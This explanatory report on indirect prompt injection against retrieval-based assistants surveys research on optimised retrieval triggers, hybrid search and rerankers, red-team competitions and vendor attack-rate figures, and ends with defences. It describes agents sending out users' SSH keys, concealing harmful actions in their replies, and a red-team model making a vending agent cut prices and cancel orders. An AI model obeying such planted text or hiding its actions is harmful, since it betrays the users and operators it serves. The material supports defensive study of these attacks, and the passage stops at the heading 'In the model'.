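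### One document against a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections for testing search engines, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. The largest, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted a single document containing an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, then checked whether the system ranked it among the top five. Without tuning, the document never reached the top five in any collection.

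The researchers then split the planted text in two. The "attack fragment" carries the instruction, and the "trigger fragment", a short string of tokens in front of it, serves only to win retrieval. With *E* for the embedding model, *q* for the question, *x* for the trigger and *a* for the attack fragment, the system retrieves the planted text when

$$\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,a)\big) > s_k$$

where the double bar means that one text follows the other, and *s*ₖ is the similarity of the *k*-th best honest document. The trigger doesn't need to make sense to a reader. An automated search tries random strings of tokens, keeps those that bring the whole text closest to the question, and draws new candidates that resemble them. It needs only the embeddings that a provider's public interface returns, so the attacker doesn't have to see inside the model or read the corpus.

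With triggers of five to ten tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect on seven of the 11 collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder. On these two, triggers of about 15 tokens usually put the planted document in the top five for more than 80% of questions, and sometimes 90%. Copying the question into the planted text worked less well, with a retrieval rate of only about 20% on ArguAna.

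The attack cost about $0.21 per question with embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. An attacker could prepare for a thousand guessed questions for about $210 at the lower price. A trigger also raised the similarity of attack fragments other than the one it was made for, so the attacker could reuse it with a new instruction.

In their USENIX Security abstract, Chang and colleagues claim nearly 100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models. But they tested all 11 benchmarks on only one fairly small open model, and compared the eight models on a single benchmark of financial questions. On that benchmark, a trigger made for OpenAI's model reached the top five results for about 80% of questions. The results still show that a newer or larger embedding model does not by itself protect against the attack.

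### Corpus competition

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to corpus competition, their term for the similarity between the question and the *k*-th best legitimate document. A planted document has to beat this score to be retrieved.

Suppose two companies' systems each receive the earlier question about a hotel in Leeds and pass five documents to the model. In both systems, a planted document scores 0.78. The first company has one expenses policy and little else about travel, while the second has kept every yearly version of its expenses policy.

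| Honest document | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Fifth (the corpus competition) | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The planted document ranks second at the first company and enters the context, but it ranks sixth at the second company and is left out. The first company could add a million engineering drawings to its corpus without changing its result, because none of the drawings would score anywhere near 0.64 for a question about hotels.

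The measured values show the same pattern. On NFCorpus, a biomedical collection, competition averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Size was a poor guide. FEVER has 5.4 million documents and was as easy to attack as NFCorpus, which has only 3,633 by the count of Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. (Chang and colleagues list it at ten times that size, but the comparison holds either way.)

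Qian did find that a larger collection gave slightly more protection. As a collection grew 210-fold, from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of questions for which the planted document reached the top ten fell by only 12 percentage points, from 86.4% to 74.2%. The two findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues compared collections on different subjects, while Qian kept adding Wikipedia passages to one collection, and some of those passages would have competed with the planted documents for the same questions.

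A company is therefore most exposed on subjects where it has few good documents. The same applies when an attacker invents a product that no other web page describes, since the attacker's page then has no competition.

### A test on real email

Chang and colleagues also tested complete attacks on the Enron emails, a public archive from the failed energy company. They chose a user who had sent and received more than 50 emails, had a language model write ten questions the user might often ask, and planted one email for each question. In the most serious attack, the email was meant to make the assistant run a program that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

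The researchers ran this attack on a single agent with several tools and on a team of agents with different jobs. They planted one email per question and ran each test five times. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Set-up | Model | Instruction placed in context | Email with the question copied in | Email with a trigger | Email with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
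| Single agent | GPT-4o mini | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Team of agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| Team of agents | GPT-4o mini | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4o obeyed the planted email in 2% to 4% of attempts when it worked alone but in up to 80% when it worked in a team. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program trusted a teammate's code without having seen the planted email or the user's question. OpenAI has since replaced both models tested several times, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The difference between the set-ups is more interesting, because dividing the work can keep one agent from seeing evidence that would have made it suspicious.

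The email test is weaker evidence about retrieval than the 80% figure suggests. For most of the attacker's goals, copying the question into the planted email put it in the top five every time, so the other emails in the mailbox were easy to outrank. The exception was a self-spreading phishing email, which the agents retrieved 56% of the time with GPT-4o when it contained a copy of the question and every time when it had a trigger. The trigger worked even though the agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes heavily.

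### What the attacker has to know

An attacker using this method must guess what someone will ask, but not the exact wording. When Chang and colleagues reworded the questions, retrieval fell by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and tuning the trigger on several wordings at once removed the loss. But their rewordings kept the original meaning, and a trigger made for a question about hotel expenses would not work for one about parental leave.

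Sung and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing part of a question. They took 162 long questions from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and planted five documents for each. When the planted documents contained two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its significant words, at least one of the documents reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. An attacker who knows how a company's staff talk about a subject may need only a rough idea of the question to get planted text retrieved, though SciFact is a small corpus of 5,183 documents.

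Earlier attacks require the attacker to know the user's question, which *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a serious weakness. Its attack works on any question, but the attacker must also be able to add text to what the user types, for example through a compromised browser plugin. An outsider who can only plant documents doesn't have that access.

The attacker also has to guess the embedding model, and triggers transfer unevenly between models. Triggers made on one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked well on the other Qwen models, but a trigger from the smallest one reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Triggers made on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across all the models tested. Qian's attack, which uses fluent text instead of odd tokens, reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions on five retrieval models it wasn't built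 for. Changing the embedding model may stop some prepared attacks, but it isn't a reliable defence.

The trigger's position can also matter. OpenAI's model retrieved almost none of the planted documents when the researchers moved the trigger from the start to the twentieth position. Many systems also split long documents into passages, as the EchoLeak researchers assumed Copilot did, and a trigger can help retrieve only the passage that contains it.

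### Keyword search and reranking

Chang and colleagues tested their attack only on systems that search by embeddings, and they acknowledge that keyword search and reranking might weaken it. This gap is important because *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid search as the mainstream approach and reranking as part of the usual design.

Hybrid search combines embeddings with keywords. The standard keyword formula, BM25, gives a document credit for each word it shares with the question, and more credit for rare words. One way to combine the two is a weighted average:

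$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,b(q,d)$$

Here *v* is the embedding score and *b* the keyword score, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between them. A reranker then reorders the best candidates using a slower model that reads the question and the documents together. Later studies have tested other attacks against these obstacles, but not the trigger that Chang and colleagues designed, so how well it would work against them is still unknown.

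Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reports the most encouraging result for defenders. His attack plants two documents and succeeds only if both reach the top five. In a corpus of 67,941 computer security posts, it succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid search. The attack tuned the documents to lie close to the question in the embedding space, but they shared too few words with it to score well on keywords.

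The protection disappeared when Thornton tuned the documents for both scores at once. The system then retrieved both documents in all 25 trials at each of three settings of α, although these trials used a sample of only 2,000 posts. His abstract gives a success rate of 20% to 44% for this attack, but that counts only documents that also stayed out of the results for unrelated questions. That condition matters to an attacker who wants to remain hidden, but the text reached the context either way. On FEVER, hybrid search did not stop any of the attacks, even without the extra tuning.

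Keyword matching can help an attacker who copies the question, because the copy matches every word. For each question, Sung and colleagues planted one document containing the question and an injected instruction. Hybrid search ranked it in the top ten for every question on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a modern system with a large corpus, because the test used small collections and an old semantic search method. But when they repeated the test with a newer embedding model and five planted documents per question, one or more of the five reached the top ten for at least 98.8% of questions.

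Qian tested hybrid search and reranking separately and together, with one fluent planted document per question and an attacker who knew the embedding model. The attacker's goal was a false answer, so the last column does not measure whether the model followed an instruction.

| Search method | Planted document in the top five | In the top ten | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
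| Hybrid | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Embeddings and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid and reranker, with the attack adapted to both | Not given | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Each addition helped, but with all of them in place, the planted document still reached the top five for more than half of the questions. Larger rerankers did somewhat better than the one in the table, but Qian did not test an adapted attack against them.

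Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, came closest to testing the original objection. They compared attacks placed directly in the context with the same attacks sent through a complete system. They edited Amazon product listings to make a shopping assistant recommend the products. Each listing ranked tenth before the edit, and an attack succeeded if the product appeared among the assistant's three recommendations.

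| Kind of planted text | Success when placed in the context | Success through the full system |
|---|---|---|
| A standard command to override the task | 41–46% | 12–17.5% |
| Text that a language model wrote and revised | 44.5–58.5% | 39.5–59% |
| Strings of tokens tuned on the answering model | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–2.5% |

The standard command did badly because it diluted the product description, so the search often dropped the listing from its top ten. Text written by a language model kept the description relevant and lost much less of its effect. One such method repeated the shopper's query several times, and its text did better through the full system than when placed directly in the context. Studies that skip retrieval therefore overstate the danger of crude injections, but not necessarily of careful ones.

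Yin and colleagues also found that a reranker can make attacks more successful. Their reranker was a language model, so the planted text could influence it before any text reached the answering model. With the search results held fixed, the standard command moved a listing from tenth place to about fourth. Across all seven attacks, adding the reranker raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, and passing on only its top five results reduced that increase by less than five points.

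*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested models trained as rerankers. A relevant planted passage with instructions simply added at the end stayed in the top five about two thirds of the time. When a language model worked the aim of those instructions into the passage's wording, the rate rose to 85–91%. The tests gave the passage straight to the reranker, so these figures don't show whether the first search would have found it.

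Yin and colleagues used one fairly small model and tested only product search, with listings that were already relevant before the edit. A seller with a genuine product has that advantage, but a stranger writing to a company's mailbox may not. Real shopping sites also use ratings and sales history to rank products, and these are harder to fake than a product description.

### Where retrieval is a barrier

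How much of this applies to a given product depends on how text gets into its context.

| Path | What planted text has to get past |
|---|---|
| Large corpus searched by similarity | The *k*-th best honest document, for a question the attacker has guessed |
| Mailbox or shared drive that the assistant searches | The same, often with few competing documents |
| Web search | The search engine's ranking, then the model's choice of which results to open |
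| Web page that the user asks the assistant to open | No ranking |
| Uploaded file that the software includes whole | No ranking |

Web search is a different barrier because search engines also consider things outside a page's text, such as links from other sites. An attacker can't supply those with a few well-chosen tokens, but people have manipulated search rankings for decades, and the fake Python package site that Zscaler found was built to rank well. Tests that rank pages only by their text are a poor substitute for a commercial search engine. *SearchInject* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, without a filter, planted pages reached the top ten about 94% of the time with keyword search and 92% with hybrid search. A follow-up of 104 cases confirmed none in which such a page then took control of the model's answer, so a high retrieval rate does not show that an attack works.

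When the software includes an uploaded file whole, text planted in it doesn't need to be retrieved, so the chance that an attack works is the rate at which the model obeys text in its context. For a corpus, that rate has to be multiplied by the chance of retrieval. Suppose a model follows a certain planted instruction one time in ten. In an uploaded contract, the instruction has a 10% chance of being followed. In a corpus with hybrid search and a reranker, if Qian's rate of 54.7% for the top five applies, the chance falls to about 5.5% for each question the attacker guessed correctly, and to almost nothing for other questions.

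## How often models follow planted instructions, and the risk over many queries

The one-in-ten rate in that example was an assumption. In tests of recent models, planted text has succeeded anywhere from never to more than half the time. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on how good the planted text is, what tools the model has, and whether other software checks the model's inputs and attempted actions.

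### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

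In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the model called tools such as a mailbox or a shop. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with an ordinary user request. The participant then wrote text for one slot in an email, file or web page that the model was about to read. In one scenario, the user asked for any urgent emails. The participant controlled part of a marketing email and had to make the model mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

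An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply concealed this from the user. (Seven scenarios used only the check on the action, and two only the check on the reply.)

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
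| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of the other 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Because of the concealment rule, the rates understate how often models obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the check on its reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter passed, so its 0.5% rate means it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A user who reads the reply carefully might notice some of these actions, but only after they have happened.

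Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text, because the participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. However, the participants varied in skill, and beginners' failed attempts lower the success rate.

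The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, which gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker could do. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, 53%. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

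Some attack texts also worked for many different purposes. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly (−0.31) with how often attacks on it succeeded, and the correlation could have arisen by chance.

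### Claude models by task and safeguard

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of any large developer in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The technology news site VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No attack on the model's coding agent succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer screen with extended thinking on (writing out its reasoning before acting), the first attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

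Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares that model with Opus 4.8, released in May. Each cell below shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are with extended thinking on.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
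|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The safeguard in the browser tests is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The reported figure of zero successes in 129 browser scenarios, with or without extended thinking, is correct for Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios.

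Many users have a setup that neither browser figure covers. Anthropic's Cowork agent always runs the probes, but a user may not have auto mode on, and Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone. Comparing the Opus 4.8 results with other companies' disclosures, VentureBeat notes that the API lacks the product safeguards and advises buyers not to accept a product's figure for an API deployment.

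Changing the safeguards can matter as much as changing the model. VentureBeat reports that the Opus 4.8 card lists a browser rate of 0.5% for that model with safeguards and extended thinking. The Opus 5 card lists 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with auto mode. Both cards list 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the improvement probably came from the surrounding software.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect. Turning it off raised the rate for unprotected Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. In the competition's reruns, Kimi K2 followed 30% of the attacks with thinking on and 35% with it off.

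Anthropic also tested its models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which was built from a later round of the competition and contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. Without safeguards, Opus 5 followed the planted text 0.2% of the time on a single attempt, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%.

### Other developers' figures

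| Developer | System | Attack success rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% per attempt | OpenAI's automated attacker |
| Google | Gemini 3 | None published | None |
| Meta | Guardrail software for Llama models | 1.75%, against 17.6% without it | AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks |

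The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks, so the ratio of 8.5 to 2.0 doesn't show that Astra is about four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. For example, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's. The safeguards also differed, because Anthropic tested its own models without any and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

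OpenAI's internal test is harder still to compare. It uses attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained for that purpose, and OpenAI reports the share that the tested model resists. For indirect attacks, that share rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test partly measures how well Astra resists a kind of attacker it was trained against.

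The two kinds of test can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for how often indirect attacks succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the safest. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic found Luna the least safe, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, against 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

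Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors, but VentureBeat found no attack success rate in Google's safety documents when it compared the disclosures after the release of Opus 4.8. Outside tests partly fill this gap. The competition's reruns support Google's claim, since Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45%. Anthropic's benchmark includes the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the competition had used that model to find the attacks, which puts the model at a disadvantage. Meta's figure measures how well its guardrails work on a public benchmark and is little evidence of how often a Meta model follows planted text in a product.

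### What repeated attempts add

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, *p* is 0.002 and *k* is 15, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding can explain only part of the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The formula also gives higher rates than those measured for other models, and the difference grows with the number of attempts.

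| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

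The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They also show how much the rate depends on the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate was 0.5% in the competition, 2.5% in the reruns and 4.7% in these tests, which used only attacks the testers considered very strong.

The formula overestimates because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios. In one of them, planted text works 20% of the time, and in the other 99 it never works. The average for a single attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. Fifteen attempts almost guarantee success in the easy scenario (96%) but achieve nothing elsewhere, so the average rises only to about 1%. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the rate in scenario *i* and *p̄* is the average over *n* scenarios,

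$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The two sides are equal for more than one attempt only if every scenario is equally easy to attack.

Anthropic's other results show this clustering directly. In the browser tests, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and succeeded in 3.70% of their attempts on unprotected Opus 5. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. In the computer-screen tests, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

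Repeated attempts can also help an attacker more than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a person who sees an attack fail can rewrite it, as Radware's researchers did with the ShadowLeak email. In the competition, successes against several models rose more steeply after about 4,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found methods that worked and were reusing them.

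An attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half succeeded again for the Claude and GPT models. An operator may therefore see successful attacks in clusters. If one user's assistant follows the instructions planted in a page, the next user's may well do the same, because both assistants run on the same model and read the same text.

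### Standing exposure

The same rates look different to an operator whose system reads outside text all day. Let *N* be the number of retrieved items that reach the model each day, *f* the share that carry an attack, and *p* the chance that the model follows one. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$S = 365\times N\times f\times p$$

Suppose a company's assistants retrieve 200,000 items a day and one in 100,000 carries an attack. Two attacks then reach the model each day. If 0.2% of them succeed, the company would see about 1.5 successful attacks a year. The 0.2% rate comes from a test, but the retrieval volume and the share of items carrying attacks are assumptions.

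The share of retrieved pages that carry an attack is the least certain of these numbers. Khodayari and colleagues found an attack on one web page in 124,000, but this is only a rough guide because assistants don't choose pages at random. If the share were one in a million, the company could expect about one successful attack every seven years. The success rate matters just as much. The company could expect about 23 successful attacks a year at GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% on the same benchmark, and 62 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5% in the competition.

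Even the 0.2% rate might not apply to this company. It comes from attacks that testers selected because they worked on several models. A crude command on a web page would probably succeed less often, while an attacker who studied the company and tailored the text to its assistant could succeed more often.

Whether the attacks are independent doesn't change the expected number of successful attacks, but it does change how they are spread over time. If they are independent, the company has about a 23% chance of a year with no successful attacks. If most successes come from a few planted pages that many employees' assistants read, the company could go several years without any and then have a dozen in a week.

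This expected loss is a standing exposure, a risk present in every ordinary use of the system whether or not anyone is known to be attacking it. The company in the example is exposed even on days when no attack arrives. An incident, by contrast, is a single event in which someone plants a text, an assistant reads it and something happens as a result. It has a date and usually a victim, and someone can investigate it and close the case.

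A system can remain vulnerable without being attacked. Companies using Copilot, for example, were exposed to EchoLeak until Microsoft fixed it, although nobody has found a case of its use against them.

A clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the most successful attacks leave no sign in the reply and are the hardest to notice. If the company in the illustration noticed one success in ten, it would expect to notice 0.15 a year. If the successes were independent, it would have an 86% chance of noticing none in a year. Its managers could reasonably report that no attack had succeeded, but within a year or two that report would probably be false.

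### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Some people read the Opus 5 results as a turning point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests this in its headline, but the article explains that the zero result applies only with auto mode on. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that the success rate "drops to ~0" with several layers of defence.

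Newer models follow planted instructions much less often. In two months, the attack success rate against Anthropic's Opus models in a browser without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, and the failure rate of OpenAI's models against its own attacker fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The 2023 demonstrations are out of date as evidence that models simply follow any instructions on a web page.

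But zero successes in a test do not prove that the rate is zero. When none of *n* independent trials succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate at about 3/*n*. Anthropic's 129 scenarios with ten attempts each make 1,290 trials, which gives a limit of 0.23%. That is slightly more than the 0.2% in the illustration, so the browser result can't rule out a rate that would produce more than one success a year. Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so it may be fairer to count scenarios instead. In that case, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still have a weakness that ten attempts would expose.

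Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Developers also retire tests once their models score near the maximum. Anthropic has dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests.

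Even tests that use an adaptive attacker don't always adapt it to the newest model. In its coding test, Anthropic ran Gray Swan's automated attacker on Opus 5, but the attacker had practised on the same scenarios only against earlier models. Anthropic has previously invited people to attack its latest model directly for rewards, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's card.

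The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test against GPT-5.1 on the company's own copy of the competition's scenarios. Human testers found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. The upper bound that Dziemian and colleagues claim for their rates can therefore only apply to attackers about as skilled as their participants. GPT-5.1 is an older model, and OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but other people can train attackers too.

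Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That is true only of attackers who have to experiment on the victim, and an attacker can often practise on a copy first. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of a vending machine system that an AI agent managed in OpenAI's office. When GPT-Red then attacked the real agent, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Many companies use the same few commercial assistants, so an attacker can buy an account and practise without the victim seeing anything.

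A company that moves to a newer model can't assume it will be more resistant to planted instructions. Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic had not put on general sale, had an attack success rate of 5.9% in browser tests without safeguards, according to figures VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.8 system card. Its successor, Mythos 5, had a rate of 29.7% in the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was also less resistant than Opus 4.7 in coding.

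According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C reached a similar conclusion for the NCSC that month. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases. A reader replied that nobody has proved the general claim and that a different architecture might avoid the problem. The objection is fair, because the proof by Pant and colleagues covers only the standard design and assumes one step of the argument.

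Much of this dispute is about what "solved" means. OpenAI's statement is about a guarantee, which the Opus 5 and Astra results don't provide. Cherny's is about how often attacks succeed in a particular product with every safeguard on. The evidence for that is good, but it comes from Anthropic's own tests. A low success rate may be enough for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but it may not be for one that reads 200,000 items a day and can send money, because a single successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves in a year.

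## Measures that reduce the exposure

An operator can act before text enters the corpus, when the system retrieves it, while the model processes it, or before the model's output takes effect. The first three make an attack less likely to succeed, and the last limits the damage if it does.

### Before retrieval

The simplest measure is to limit who can add to the corpus. A company can keep incoming email, customer enquiries and public comments away from its assistant, or have an employee approve each outside document first. But staff often want help with these messages, so the restriction removes much of the assistant's value. It also fails when an employee pastes outside text into an internal record.

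If outside content has to stay, the software can give each document a provenance label that records who supplied it and how it arrived. The label has no effect until other software uses it, for example to exclude some sources from sensitive tasks.

Operators can also scan documents for planted instructions, either when the documents are added or when they are retrieved. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combined scanning with provenance labels in a customer-support chatbot that searched 500 documents. The software labelled each part of the context as coming from the operator, the user or a retrieved document, and instructed the model never to let a document override the operator. It also removed or flagged retrieved passages that matched known attack phrases.

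These steps cut the average attack success rate across GPT-4o and two small open models from 71.4% to 51.8%. Adding a filter on users' messages and a check on finished answers lowered it to 11.3%. The complete system wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions and added about 61 milliseconds to each reply.

These figures mix direct and indirect attacks, and only 100 of the 284 attacks in the final test were indirect. The attacks were not designed to beat this defence, yet 32 got through. Eight of those used documents that hinted at a different behaviour, whereas the scanner looked for explicit commands. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifiers in a similar way, by addressing a human reader. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

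### At retrieval

Before retrieving a file, an assistant should check that the user asking the question may open it. This protects confidentiality but doesn't make the file's author trustworthy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label that make the difference clear. Let *R*(*x*) be the people who may read a text *x*, and *W*(*x*) the people who may have written some of it. When the software combines two texts, the labels change in opposite directions:

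$$R(xy)=R(x)\cap R(y),\qquad W(xy)=W(x)\cup W(y)$$

Suppose Ben's assistant combines a pay review, which Asha wrote and only she and Ben may read, with an email from a supplier to Ben and Chloe. Only Ben may read the result, but it contains text from both Asha and the supplier. A permission check keeps the pay review from Chloe but still lets the supplier's text into the assistant's context, because Ben may read it.

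Permission checks still help because they limit what a misled assistant can leak. An assistant that uses one powerful account for every employee loses that limit, so a planted email could direct it to files that the person asking is not allowed to open.

The software can also search internal and outside sources separately. For a question about the expenses policy, it could search the finance department's documents but not the mailbox. The hotel's letter from the earlier example would then never reach the context, but the assistant also couldn't tell the employee what the hotel charges. For web search, an operator can restrict the assistant to approved sites. That would exclude the fake DeBank page, but also useful pages that nobody has thought to approve. Comments on an approved site can still contain planted text.

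### In the model

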